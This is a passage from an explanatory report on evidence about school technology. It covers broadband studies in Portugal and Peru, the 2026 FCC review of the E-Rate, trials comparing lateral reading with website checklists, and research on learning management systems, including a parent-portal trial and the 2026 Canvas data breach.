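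In their review of earlier research, Tecza and colleagues cite a Texas study by Chen, Mittal and Sridhar in which spending on internet access raised test results in grades 3 to 11. They also cite small gains in Brazil and in New Zealand, where broadband raised primary schools' pass rates by about one percentage point.

### Lower exam results in Portugal

Portugal's government launched its programme to connect schools to broadband in 2004 and finished by January 2006, so there was no large group of unconnected schools to serve as a comparison. Rodrigo Belo, Pedro Ferreira and Rahul Telang instead compared schools by how much they used their connections. They had monthly traffic figures for more than 900 schools and results from the national exams in Portuguese and mathematics at the end of ninth grade, when pupils are about 15.

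In a simple comparison, schools that used the internet more had improved slightly more by 2008. But a well-run school might both use the internet more and improve faster for other reasons. To address this, *Broadband in Schools* (Belo, Ferreira and Telang, 2010) used each school's distance from the telephone exchange. Most of the schools had broadband over ordinary telephone lines, which gets slower with distance. Schools further away had worse connections and used them less, for reasons unrelated to how good the school was. If distance affects exam results only through internet use, it can stand in for random assignment.

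This method reversed the result. Average use in 2008, about 51 gigabytes a month, lowered a school's average exam score by about 5 points out of 100, roughly one standard deviation of school averages. Scores were rising nationally at the time, so heavy users improved less than they otherwise would have. The estimate for 2009 was less than half as large and no longer significant, which suggested the harm was wearing off. But in the final version of the study, *Broadband in School*, Belo, Ferreira and Telang (2014) put the loss between 2005 and 2009 at 0.78 standard deviations.

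The estimated effect is suspiciously large. The study is reasonable evidence that broadband did harm in Portugal, but poor evidence of how much. The margin of error in the 2010 version runs from less than one point to almost ten, so the true loss could be fairly small. The assumption about distance is also doubtful. Pupils tend to live near their schools, so those at schools close to an exchange probably had faster broadband at home as well. *Spillovers from Wiring Schools with Broadband* (2016), by the same team, found that an average level of broadband use at school made households with children 20% more likely to get broadband. The government was also giving students laptops during these years. Some of the damage may therefore have happened at home and not in lessons.

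Belo and colleagues thought distraction was the most likely cause of the lower exam scores. In a survey of slightly older students, 72% of boys played games online, compared with 35% of girls, and the estimated loss in scores was larger for boys. It was also largest in schools that had been doing badly before broadband arrived. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference between boys' and girls' losses could be due to chance. Schools that blocked sites such as YouTube did relatively better, which fits the distraction explanation, although stricter schools may differ in other ways.

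### Growing gains in Peru

Peru connected its schools gradually, which gave researchers a better comparison. Between 2007 and 2020 some 11,300 public primary schools went online, most of them through the national programme Plan Huascarán. Nearly all second-graders, aged about seven, took a national test in mathematics and reading each year. *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, 2021) uses the scores of about 2.3 million of these children from 2007 to 2016. It tracks each school's results before and after its connection and compares the changes with those in schools not yet online.

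In the first year, mathematics scores rose by 0.028 SD and reading scores by 0.018 SD. By the fifth year, the gains had reached 0.111 SD in mathematics and 0.063 SD in reading. The mathematics gain would take an average child from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Each year's test covered a new class of second-graders, so by the fifth year the schools had had five years to learn how to use the internet, but the children tested had not had five years of internet lessons.

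Plan Huascarán favoured larger schools and required them to have electricity and a secure computer room, so the connected schools were not a random sample. But their scores had not been rising unusually fast before they went online, and the gains remained after Kho and colleagues controlled for changes in computers, textbooks and teacher numbers. The five-year figures can only come from schools connected by about 2011, which might have benefited more than those connected later. The researchers also tried a method that allows for such differences and got almost identical results. Something they did not measure may still have improved in the same schools a few years after connection, but this is the strongest study of school internet access so far.

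The short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions, as Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) noted in the journal version of the Peruvian study. The study lists several trials of computers and laptops in developing countries, including Peru's own laptop programme, that ran for 5 to 22 months in at most 318 schools. Their estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 SD, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Peru's first-year gain from the internet was smaller than any of these, and it was detectable only because the data covered more than 23,000 schools. The California study would have missed a gain of that size.

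### Why the results differ

Distraction explains part of the pattern. The Peruvian pupils were seven years old and presumably used the internet with a teacher supervising, if at all, while the Portuguese pupils were teenagers who often stayed after lessons to use the school's computers. In Florida, too, the negative results were clearer in middle schools than in elementary schools.

Studies of home internet, where supervision is weakest, also suggest that access without a teacher does little for test scores. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access* describes a trial that gave Peruvian children laptops and internet access at home. Their digital skills improved but their wider learning did not, and they mostly visited sites for entertainment and communication. *Expanded High-Speed Broadband Internet Access at Home and Student Achievement* (Pardo, Schachner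 and colleagues, 2026) found slight harm from a US federal subsidy for home broadband, using data from 7,825 school districts from 2021–22 to 2023–24. Where twice as many households took up the subsidy, poorer pupils' scores fell by 0.02 SD in mathematics and 0.05 SD in reading. A check on better-off pupils, whose families the subsidy was not meant for, supported the finding. Neither study shows what happens when a school goes online.

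Teachers may matter more. Five years after going online, Peruvian schools were 30% more likely than before to have a teacher with formal computer training, and test scores rose as these teachers arrived. This doesn't prove the teachers caused the gains, since anything else that grew slowly would show the same pattern. But it is consistent with the American surveys, in which most teachers felt unprepared, and with Belo and colleagues' advice that schools train teachers when they install broadband.

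Time to adapt cannot be the whole explanation, because North Carolina's high schools had thirteen years and showed no gain. Peru's schools also started from a much lower level. In 2007 only 6% of second-graders there met the national standard in mathematics, and a connection gave teachers lesson materials that many of them could not get otherwise, whereas American teachers already had textbooks and libraries. To separate these explanations, a government would have to connect a group of schools, randomly choose which of them also receive teacher training, and follow those with and without training for at least five years.

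### The 2026 review

The E-Rate's future is now in doubt. *Trump's support for AI in schools could be undercut* (Meltzer, 2026) describes the programme as the fifth-largest source of federal funding for schools. In June 2026 the FCC opened a review with a notice, *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services*. The FCC asked whether the programme still advances learning and whether to narrow it now that almost every school is online. It is also considering ending the programme or making the money conditional on limits to screen time. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in his statement on the review that school districts had "experimented with a massive increase in screen time for students". The second and last round of public comments closed in November.

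Much of the evidence in the notice concerns screens in general. It cites international data in which students who spent five to seven hours a day on devices at school scored 12 points lower in mathematics than those who spent three to five. It also cites the fall in American reading and mathematics scores as classroom screen use has risen. These correlations do not show that screens lowered scores. Schools may give more device time to students who are already struggling, and scores could have fallen for many reasons, including the pandemic. The studies of the E-Rate itself are better evidence, and they give little reason to expect that cutting the subsidy would raise scores.

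Cutting the E-Rate would cost schools money, because they now depend on the internet for much besides teaching. According to NPR, 48 states have exams with an online component, and many schools use internet-based systems to record attendance and track buses. Keith Krueger, who heads the Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology staff, told LA School Report that the E-Rate "is a connectivity program" and "not an education program". As a connectivity programme, it has succeeded. Riley had promised more than connectivity in 1997, but Tecza and colleagues point out that the body that runs the E-Rate supports no evaluations of it, despite having more than $200 million for administrative expenses.

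## Teaching students to judge websites

As schools went online, teachers and librarians had to show students how to decide which websites to trust. From the early 2000s many of them taught checklists, which spread as handouts between libraries and classrooms with hardly any testing. Good trials came more than a decade later and tested a different method.

### Checklists and rules of thumb

The best-known checklist is the CRAAP test, short for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Blakeslee, a librarian at California State University, Chico, introduced it in *The CRAAP Test* (2004). Students ask whether a page is up to date, whether it suits their topic, who wrote it, whether it has sources or spelling mistakes, and why it exists. The full version has 27 questions. While planning a workshop, Blakeslee found that she couldn't remember the usual criteria and doubted that students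 would, so she rearranged them into a memorable word.

Mike Caulfield, who promotes a rival method, traces the usual criteria for judging websites to lists that librarians used in the 1970s to decide which books and journals to buy (*A Short History of CRAAP*, Hapgood blog, 2018). In the mid-1990s librarians began applying the same lists to websites, and then taught them to students.

Teachers added rules of thumb, such as trusting .org and .edu addresses over .com ones and avoiding Wikipedia. Reich, who began teaching web searching to high school history students in 2003, recalls in the Stuff article that all this seemed reasonable and "evidence-informed". Librarians had relied on the criteria for decades, many .org sites did belong to charities, and anyone could edit Wikipedia. Ziv and Bene (2022) point out in *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* that misspellings and amateurish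 graphics were also fair grounds for suspicion on the early web.

Anyone can register a .org address, and a group that wants to look trustworthy can hire a designer and add a list of references. Wikipedia, by contrast, restricts who can edit the pages that attract the most vandalism. Ziv and Bene cite a study in which 3,446 American high school students evaluated a .org site that denied human-caused climate change. About 96% did not find its links to the fossil fuel industry, and many gave the .org address as a reason to trust it.

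Some evidence against checklists predates the CRAAP test. In 1998, according to Caulfield, Ann Scholz-Crane asked students to evaluate two flawed websites, giving a list of criteria to one group but not the other. Both groups used much the same criteria, so the list added little to what students already did. Only 7 of 25 students noticed that the organisation behind one of the sites had produced the press release they were reading. No student showed any sign of having looked beyond the page, while all four librarians who did the exercise had done so. The study was small, but it tested the method directly, and checklists became more popular after it.

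### How fact checkers judge a website

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared 10 historians with PhDs, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University to find out how skilled people judge websites. Each person thought aloud while working on six tasks with live websites for about 45 minutes, and could search the internet freely.

In one task, fact checkers, historians and students had ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is a professional body with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as likely to be bullied. All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians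 would not choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College.

Fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, usually to find out what the organisation was. Nine of the students never left it. They liked its abstract, references, tidy layout and .org address, and seven of the historians also commented on the references. Checklists direct students to many of these features.

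Wineburg and McGrew call the fact checkers' method lateral reading: leaving an unfamiliar page and opening new tabs to see what others say about its source. The method was not always faster. Students were the quickest to find out who had paid for a lawsuit, taking 1 minute 42 seconds against the fact checkers' 2 minutes 8 seconds, but more of them relied on partisan sites.

With groups this small, a few unusual people can change the result, and two of the historians worked much like fact checkers. Fact checkers also know a lot about which publications are reliable, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from that knowledge rather than their method. Wineburg and McGrew also didn't ask anyone to use a checklist.

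### One website judged both ways

Another site in the study, minimumwage.com, carried an article arguing that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food would cost more and jobs would be scarcer. A student using the CRAAP test, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, would find little wrong with it. The article was fairly recent and directly about the minimum wage, and its links led to the *New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The "About" page named the site's owner as the Employment Policies Institute and described it as a nonprofit organisation that sponsored nonpartisan research by economists at major universities.

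One fact checker looked at the article for six seconds before opening the "About" page and then, in a new tab, the institute's own site. She found the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful". After about half a minute she searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a site that tracks lobbying. It described the institute as one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the address and seen no sign of an institute there. She followed the citation to a radio report, searched it for the institute's name to confirm the quotation, and had her answer in a little over two minutes.

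The firm, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All 10 fact checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, as did 6 historians and 10 of the 25 students. A student who knows that restaurants have an interest in low wages has good reason to look for other economists' estimates before quoting the article's, although that interest doesn't make the article wrong.

Few checklists directed students to look beyond the page they were judging, although a search can answer a question like "who is the author?" Wesleyan University's list, which Ziv and Bene examined, had 29 questions, only two of which directed students to leave the page.

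### Trials in classrooms

Fact checkers might simply be good at judging websites, so researchers next tried teaching their method, lateral reading, to ordinary students. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known trial, held in the high schools of one midwestern American district. In a compulsory government course, 271 students had six one-hour lessons in lateral reading over three months, while 228 had the usual lessons.

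In one of the lessons that Wineburg and colleagues published with the study, students judge the Against Malaria Foundation's website, first by its appearance and then by searching. The site has a .com address, a plain design and bright red tabs asking for money. By searching, they learn that it belongs to a well-regarded charity that the charity evaluator GiveWell considers highly cost-effective. Students thus see that lateral reading can also give them reason to trust a site that looks dubious.

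In a Stanford news article, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, Andrews (2022) reports that the taught students did twice as well on the final test as on the first, though they still earned only half the possible points. "Twice as well" overstates the gain, which Edutopia reports as 71% for the taught students and 25% for the others, who may have improved through practice on the first test or through their ordinary lessons. If the two groups started with equal scores, the taught students finished about 37% ahead, which is still a good result for six hours of teaching. Andrews calls the study a randomised experiment, while its abstract describes a matched design with a "cluster-randomized" analysis. Whole classes or schools therefore seem to have gone into one group or the other, which makes the result less certain.

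*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at an American public university. Four instructors each taught the method to at least one class and gave at least one other class the normal civics course. The researchers scored 136 taught students and 94 others on four problems, from 0 for no effort to 4 for searching elsewhere and reaching the right verdict. The taught students averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. The difference of about 1.5 SD is very large for education research, but the test measured exactly what the lessons covered, and hardly anyone in the other classes searched at all. An easier result to interpret is that taught students earned full marks on about one problem in four, while the others earned them on almost none.

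The same students also reported how often they checked information in these ways. Before the lessons, their answers averaged between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% searched elsewhere and reached the right verdict on at least one problem. After the lessons, self-reported checking did not rise significantly more in the taught classes than in the others, so a study that relied on the questionnaire alone would have found no significant effect.

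The largest study covered 2,278 Canadian middle and high school students. CIVIX, the organisation behind the lessons, reports in *The Evidence* that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% of the time a week after it. Only 316 of these students had a comparison group, made up of 287 students with the same teachers. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) found that the taught students used lateral reading more than the comparison group did.

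The Canadian study also has the most useful evidence on how long the effect lasts. Researchers retested 994 of the taught students six weeks after the course and found no decline. But six weeks is a short time for a habit meant to last for life. The students also knew they were taking a test, and they may check less when they are scrolling on a phone at home.

Lateral reading also requires students to interpret what they find. *Measuring what matters*, which examines tests of these skills, describes answers from one biology teacher's students before and after five lessons. Of 109 answers, 8 showed an attempt at lateral reading before the lessons and 67 did afterwards. But some of the students who searched wrongly concluded that a website on climate change was credible because large companies such as Exxon Mobil had funded it.

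These trials are good evidence that ordinary students can learn the method in a few hours, but weaker evidence that it beats a checklist, because the comparison classes had ordinary government or civics lessons with no checklist. Ziv and Bene looked for a comparable trial in which a checklist had improved students' judgement and found none. Reich calls the old techniques "demonstrably ineffective", and given Scholz-Crane's result he is probably right, but nobody seems to have tested them thoroughly. The people who promote lateral reading also did much of the testing. Wineburg's group wrote the lessons for the district trial, which Google's charitable arm funded. Caulfield was one of the researchers in the college trial, whose lessons drew heavily on his work.

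Checklists were slow to disappear. Ziv and Bene reviewed the guidance of 50 leading American universities between May 2019 and April 2020 and found that 48 still offered them. Of those, 28 also advised students to look beyond the site itself. Common Sense, a nonprofit whose 2012 lesson Wineburg and McGrew listed among the checklists, now teaches lateral reading. At a librarians' conference in May 2026, the session *Fertilizing the Framework with CRAAP* still defended the CRAAP test as a set of questions to think about rather than boxes to tick. That use is easier to justify, especially once students know who is behind a page and are reading it closely.

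### AI literacy frameworks

Schools are now getting similar guidance about AI. UNESCO published a framework of AI competencies for students in 2024, and the OECD and the European Commission released a draft of their own in 2025. Reich argues that current AI literacy frameworks have about as much evidence behind them as the CRAAP test had when it was new. A framework mostly sets goals, many of which may be sensible, but it takes a trial to find out whether a given lesson achieves them.

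Evaluations of broader courses provide only partial evidence on whether AI literacy lessons work. Common Sense Media's *Media Literacy Education Works* reports that pupils in Britain improved after as little as six weeks of the publisher's own digital citizenship lessons, according to an evaluation by the London School of Economics. The lessons include some AI literacy along with much else, so the overall improvement doesn't show what the AI part contributed.

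The research on websites suggests how to test AI lessons. Students should be given a task, such as finding the errors in a chatbot's answer, because their own reports of how carefully they check are unreliable. The comparison group should get the best existing advice rather than an ordinary lesson. Researchers should also repeat the test months later with a newer AI system, since tips for spotting machine-written text or images may date as quickly as the advice to look for spelling mistakes. Lateral reading also needs retesting, because these trials took place before chatbots were common, when a student who looked up an organisation got a page of results to choose from rather than a single written answer.

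Teachers can reasonably reply that they need guidance before the research is finished. Reich calls AI an "arrival technology" because students bring it into schools without the schools deciding to adopt it. His team has interviewed nearly 100 American educators, who commonly asked not to be left to deal with it alone. This is a good reason to publish provisional advice, but advice can also do harm. A student who has learned to trust .org addresses, for example, may be easier to fool than one who has learned no rule.

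Reich expects good evidence on AI in schools to take a decade or more, but evidence on a particular set of lessons can come much sooner. The district trial of lateral reading took six lessons and one semester, and researchers could have run a similar trial of the CRAAP test in 2005.

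## Learning management systems

A learning management system is software that a school uses to distribute materials, collect assignments and record grades. Most American schools and universities now depend on one, but researchers know very little about whether these systems help students learn. Schools bought them largely to keep and share records, and few waited for trials. Nearly every school now has a system, so hardly any remain for comparison. The most informative study, which concerns the online gradebooks that many systems open to parents, suggests that prompting parents to look at them raises children's grades slightly.

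### From university courses to schools

Canvas, one of the most widely used systems, combines a gradebook, a store of lectures and course materials, a discussion board and a messaging service, according to the Associated Press' *Deal Reached With Hackers to Delete Data Stolen From the Canvas Educational Platform* (2026). Some courses also hold quizzes and exams on it. A history teacher might post a reading on Monday, collect essays on Friday and mark them on screen. The grades then go straight into the gradebook, where parents can see them that evening. Many schools also use the system to open practice software from other companies.

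Universities used these systems first. In the mid-1990s Murray Goldberg, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, developed WebCT so that lecturers could build course websites without programming. Blackboard, founded in 1997, sold a rival product and bought WebCT in 2006. Moodle appeared in 2002 as free software that any institution could run and alter. Canvas followed in 2011, and in 2014 Google released Classroom, which was free to schools.

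American school districts adopted learning management systems mostly in the 2010s (Hyde, 2019, *School District Adoption and Implementation of a Learning Management System*, doctoral thesis, University of Maryland). Many already had separate programs for student records, course materials and tests, which the newer systems combined.

When schools closed in the spring of 2020, teachers needed somewhere to post and collect work, and the use of learning management systems became nearly universal within months. Google said in early 2021 that Classroom had more than 150 million users, up from 40 million a year earlier. Instructure, which owns Canvas, says the system now has 30 million users and that half of the higher education institutions in North America use it (Treisman, 2026, *Canvas is back online, but questions — and final exam disruptions — linger*).

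### What buyers wanted

The pressure on districts to buy learning management systems was mostly administrative. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made American schools test pupils every year and report the results, so districts needed an electronic record with a unique identifier for each child. From 2009 a federal grant competition, Race to the Top, encouraged states and districts to "build data systems that measure student success". Hyde writes that this raised expectations that districts would add classroom systems to the reporting systems they already had.

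Forsyth County in Georgia expected both better learning and better records from a five-year partnership with the supplier itslearning. The partnership, announced in 2012, was meant to connect the separate stores of data in the district's record, testing and course systems. THE Journal's *Forsyth County Schools Announces Partnership for Instructional Framework Development* (2012) describes the promised result as a learning plan for each student and real-time access for students, teachers, parents and administrators. A federal grant paid for a trial to test these expectations.

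Districts may also buy a system because other districts have one. Hyde examined this explanation in one district, which the thesis calls Oak Trail. The district chose and planned its system much as a buyer with clear goals would, but once the system reached schools, Hyde found the district's actions easier to explain as an effort to meet others' expectations. A study of one district can't show how common this is.

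### How teachers and parents use the systems

As with film and radio, administrators choose the product and teachers decide how much to use it. *Nudging Technology Use* (Bergman, 2017) reports that New York City spent $95 million on its Achievement Reporting and Innovation System, then dropped it because of high costs and low use by teachers and parents.

Many teachers use only some of their system's features. Burgstrom (2016), in *The Impact of Student Completion Requirements Using an LMS*, writes that many do not know how a system can set different work for different students. Damon Linker, a lecturer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Treisman that Canvas had come to serve as a digital gradebook, and that he also kept readings, slides and old exams there. These functions are useful, but using a system this way moves materials online without changing the lesson much.

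Gradebooks are useful only when teachers keep them up to date, because a parent who sees no missing homework may reasonably assume that there is none. At a Californian middle school that Edutopia visited, the principal expected teachers to update the gradebook about once a week. Bonnie Meyers, who taught there and had children at another school in the district, said that a teacher who updated it only every three weeks was leaving parents uninformed.

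Parents have been able to check grades online since at least the early 2000s. *Parents Log On to Check Students' Progress in School* (Brown, 2003) describes a mother in Florida who looked up her 13-year-old son's grades and homework on the school's website instead of phoning the school. Parents no longer have to wait for report cards, but in *Online Portals Offer Instant Access to Grades*, Heubeck (2026) argues that instant access is not always good.

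But Bergman found that only 25% of families in 264 schools across 15 American districts had ever opened their parent account in 2013–14. He gives the share who did so at least weekly as 4% in one passage and 8% in another. Parents often used their child's login, which showed the same information, so Bergman also counted families who had used either account. That share was 57%, but it includes families in which only the student had logged in.

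Families used the portal most in schools where students were already doing well. In the top tenth of schools by test results, about 75% of families had logged in at least once, compared with about 20% in the bottom tenth. A district that replaces phone calls and letters with a portal may therefore leave parents of struggling students less informed than before.

### Small comparisons of classes

Much of the research compares a few classes with and without a system. Burgstrom, a teacher in New York State, studied one of her own eighth-grade social studies classes. Students took one unit in the usual way. In the next, they had to repeat quizzes in Schoology, a learning management system, until they got every answer right. They scored higher on the second unit's test, and 90% of their survey responses about Schoology were positive.

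The gain in Burgstrom's study may have appeared only because the second unit was easier, and there was no comparison class to rule this out. Even if the gain was real, it could have come from the rule about repeating quizzes, which a teacher could apply on paper with far more marking. Her district had already adopted Schoology for the 2016–17 school year when she finished the study in December 2016.

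*A Study on the Effectiveness of LMS* (Park, Bu and Ryoo, 2024) looked at ten calculus classes at a Korean university, three of which used a system called CLASS-Analytics. It paired 78 students from those classes with 78 from the other seven, matching them on subject, gender and answers to a questionnaire. The students who used the system improved significantly more.

Matching students does not control for differences between teachers. If one of the three classes had a teacher good enough to raise results by 0.3 SD, the average for the whole group would rise by 0.1 SD even if the software had no effect. CLASS-Analytics also included an AI tutor that explained wrong answers and set extra problems of the same kind. Students who do more calculus problems usually get better at calculus, so the study provides little evidence about a system that only stores files and grades.

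Comparisons like these tend to overstate the effect of a system. The first teachers to try one are often the keenest and tend to introduce other changes at the same time. Publication bias adds to the overstatement, because suppliers publish case studies of the schools where results improved.

### An analysis of 732 schools

Royce Kimmons of the University of Idaho avoided relying on volunteers by studying every school in one state, probably Idaho, in 2011–12 and 2012–13. He published the analysis in the *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning* in 2015, and Horowitz (2015) summarised it for the news site EdSurge in *Do Learning Management Systems Actually Improve K-12 Outcomes?* Kimmons wrote a program that searched the websites of 732 schools for traces of online systems and found 931 uses of 23 systems. Human checkers confirmed 97% of the results they examined. He then compared the findings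 with the schools' test scores.

Having a system explained 1–2% of the variance in scores, a measure of how much schools' results differ. Horowitz treats this as a 1–2% increase in performance, which is a mistake. Explained variance describes how well one can predict a school's score from knowing whether it has a system. It can be converted into a gap between the two groups of schools:

gap in SD = √(share of variance explained ÷ (share of schools with a system × share without))

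If half the schools had a system, 1% of the variance would correspond to a gap of 0.2 SD between schools with and without one, and 2% to 0.28 SD. These are standard deviations of school averages, which vary much less than individual pupils' scores. If a fifth of the variation among pupils lay between schools, the gaps would be about 0.09 and 0.13 SD on the pupil-level scale that most trials use. Effects of that size would be respectable for a school programme, and larger than "1%" suggests.

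However, there is little reason to think the systems caused the gap. Kimmons's list included Joomla, Drupal and Wix, which are tools for building ordinary websites. Joomla was associated with higher scores in both years, and general tools with higher scores than those made for education. A website builder is unlikely to improve students' reading. It is more likely that schools with good websites also had more capable staff or better-off parents. These advantages could hide a small harm from the systems, so the study does not support Horowitz's conclusion that they are unlikely to hurt achievement.

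### The trial in Forsyth County

Forsyth County's trial had a much stronger design. According to the University of Georgia Program Evaluation Group's *EngageME P.L.E.A.S.E Impact Study Results*, evaluators paired eight middle schools and four high schools by their share of struggling students, then chose one school from each pair at random. Teachers in the chosen schools were to get a recommendation engine, a part of the system that suggested materials for each student based on earlier results and learning preferences.

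The district dropped its first supplier after a year and its second a year later. The third did not have the engine ready until February 2014, and state tests followed in April and May. Teachers told the evaluators it was too late in the year to change their methods and that they were busy preparing students for the tests. Hardly anyone used the engine before the tests, so the trial could not show whether the engine worked.

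Even if everything had gone to plan, the trial also could not have measured the effect of a learning management system, because teachers in the comparison schools had the same system without the engine. The study's entry in the What Works Clearinghouse, which the Institute of Education Sciences runs for the US Education Department, confirms this.

Random assignment had also left the groups uneven. Pupils in the middle schools chosen to receive the engine were 0.10 SD ahead in mathematics before it was introduced. The evaluators adjusted for earlier scores, but with only eight schools, chance differences can easily be as large as the effect a trial is designed to detect. The comparison ended a year later, when every school had the engine.

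In another federally funded evaluation, *Improving Student Learning and Engagement Through Gamified Instruction*, Klute, Yanoski and colleagues (2019) tested iPersonalize, which combined game-like lessons with an online learning management system. Students did use the program, but the evaluation found that its effect on reading and writing was close to zero, however much they used the system. Like the Korean study, this one tested a particular way of teaching along with the software, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary systems.

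### Prompting parents to log in

Students whose families logged in to Bergman's portal at least 25 times in a year had grade averages about half a point higher than students whose families never logged in. Organised families probably both check grades more and have children who get better ones, which could explain the difference. Catherine Kershner found in a thesis on the Fairbanks, Alaska, school district that use of the online system PowerSchool rose significantly in the two years after the district introduced it, but grade averages did not. This is weak evidence against an effect, since other things may have changed over those two years and some teachers mark students relative to one another.

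Bergman therefore ran an experiment in 59 schools across three districts. He selected parents who had logged in five times or fewer, which covered 82% of students, and then picked 29 of the schools at random. In those schools, just under half of the selected families received a letter about the portal in November 2013, followed by a phone call with their username and password. The other families there received nothing, nor did any family in the remaining 30 schools.

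Over the rest of the school year, families who received the letter and call logged in about 11 more times than families in the 30 schools that received neither. Their children's grades were 0.10 SD higher. The letter cost $0.70 per student and the call $1.36, so if the result holds up, it is one of the cheapest gains in education research.

This result calls for some caution. In the 29 schools, students whose families received neither a letter nor a call gained about as much as those whose families did. Parents may have told each other about the portal, and logins also rose among the families who were not contacted. The result therefore depends on comparing 29 schools with 30 others rather than thousands of separate families, which leaves more room for chance.

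The prompts raised the share of families who ever logged in by only four percentage points. If the whole 0.10 SD gain had come from those families, their children would have improved by 2.5 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.04), which is not believable. Most of the gain must have come from families who already used the portal and began to check it more often, or from the letter itself, which may have reminded parents to ask about homework. Bergman makes the same point and declines to calculate an effect per user.

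His study also used grades as its outcome, because the data contained no standardised test scores. A parent who sees a missing assignment can make a child hand it in, which raises the grade even if the child learns little from it.

Students gained more where their teachers used the system more often, which fits Meyers's complaint about gradebooks that nobody updates. The prompts did not lead teachers to log in more often. A district repeating the experiment might benefit from updating its gradebooks first.

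### No schools left to compare

Bergman's experiment measured the effect of prompting parents in 59 schools that already had the portal. Measuring the effect of the system itself requires similar schools without one. Around 2010, a district could have introduced its system in a randomly chosen half of its schools and compared the two halves over two or three years. Few districts seem to have considered this, although most must have introduced their systems in stages anyway.

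The pandemic removed most of the remaining chances to measure the effect of learning management systems. Many schools adopted one in the same weeks that they sent children home, so comparing results before and after would mix the effect of the software with the much larger effect of closed classrooms. A school that still has no system is probably unusual in other ways, such as being very small or avoiding screens on principle.

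Researchers can still test different ways of using the learning management systems that schools already have. A district could ask teachers in randomly chosen schools to update grades every week, or switch on automatic messages about missing work for half of its families. Such trials would help schools more than a single average effect for all systems, since uploading worksheets is quite different from setting quizzes with instant feedback. But they cannot show whether students would have learned more if schools had kept paper gradebooks and spent the money on something else.

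### The Canvas breach of 2026

Learning management systems can also cause harm that test scores would not show, even with a perfect comparison group. On April 29, 2026, Instructure discovered that hackers had broken into Canvas. Langreo and Prothero (2026) report in *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools* that the hackers exploited a flaw connected with the free accounts the company offered individual teachers. A group called ShinyHunters, which had a motive to exaggerate, said it had data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools.

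Instructure said the data appeared to include names, email addresses, student numbers and messages, and that it had found no evidence of stolen passwords, birth dates or financial information. Messages can be the most sensitive, because students write to teachers about illness and trouble at home. In September Instructure gave the University of Melbourne data confirming that the breach involved messages from 2019 to May 2026. The university's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) says the university has contacted a small number of students who may face a higher risk of identity theft, and reminds others not to send confidential health information through the system.

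On May 11 Instructure announced an agreement with the hackers, who returned the data and supplied logs as proof that they had destroyed their copies. The company admitted that it could not be certain they had. PowerSchool had paid a ransom for the same kind of assurance after a breach in 2024, and the hacker then tried to extort individual districts.

The harm from the Canvas breach seems modest so far. Scroxton (2026) concluded in June that the damage to British universities was limited (*Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*). But the stolen messages can still be used later, and it is too early to know what anyone will do with them.

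A school that gave up its learning management system would still have data with other suppliers. Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026) report in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* that in October hackers stole the records of millions of current and former Californian students from the company that manages the state's tests. Merod (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity incidents hit over 50% of schools and districts in past year* that more than half of American schools and districts had a cybersecurity incident in the past year. The particular risk with a system like Canvas is that one break-in exposes thousands of schools at once.

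### Depending on one supplier

The same breach showed how much schools depend on a single company. Instructure took Canvas offline on May 7, after the hackers altered pages that some users saw when they logged in. Many universities were holding final exams. The University of Illinois postponed all exams and assignments due through Sunday, and Penn State cancelled some of its exams. Linker's students sent panicked messages because they could not open the readings for Monday's final, and most had never printed or saved them.

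Canvas was back for most users before midnight, but some institutions kept it off until they had checked that it was safe. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security training company, told Treisman that many had no clear plan for reaching students or sharing materials without it.

Linker and Tobac both doubt that a rival supplier would be any safer. Switching can also be slow, and Forsyth County's changes of supplier delayed the trial by a year. Experts told Mangrum (2026), in *Canvas is back in the classroom despite security concerns following hack*, that building their own systems probably isn't feasible for local districts. Schools can more easily reduce the damage from the next outage by keeping copies of grades and course materials elsewhere. Linker was considering a paper record of grades.

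### Judging the systems by time saved

Defenders of learning management systems can reasonably object to judging them by learning gains, since nobody judges a school's payroll software that way. If schools bought a learning management system to handle records and paperwork, the fair test is whether it does that faster and more accurately than what they used before.

A system would not have to save much time to pay for itself. If it costs $10 per pupil a year and the school has one teacher for every 15 pupils, it costs $150 per teacher. If an hour of a teacher's time costs $50, the system covers its cost by saving each teacher three hours a year, or about five minutes per school week. Training and technical support would raise the time it needs to save, but probably not beyond what a teacher could save by no longer adding up marks by hand.

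There is little evidence that teachers do save this time. Linker says that Canvas makes it very easy to calculate and weight students' scores, which is believable, but this is one lecturer's experience. Kimmons, Bergman and the Forsyth evaluators judged the effects by grades or test scores, not teachers' hours. The systems also create work, because parents who can see grades at any time expect teachers to keep them current and answer messages about them. A district that is about to change systems could measure the net effect on teachers' time by moving a randomly chosen half of its schools a term early. Teachers in both halves would record how long they spend on marking, messages and records during two ordinary weeks that term.

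## A laptop for every student

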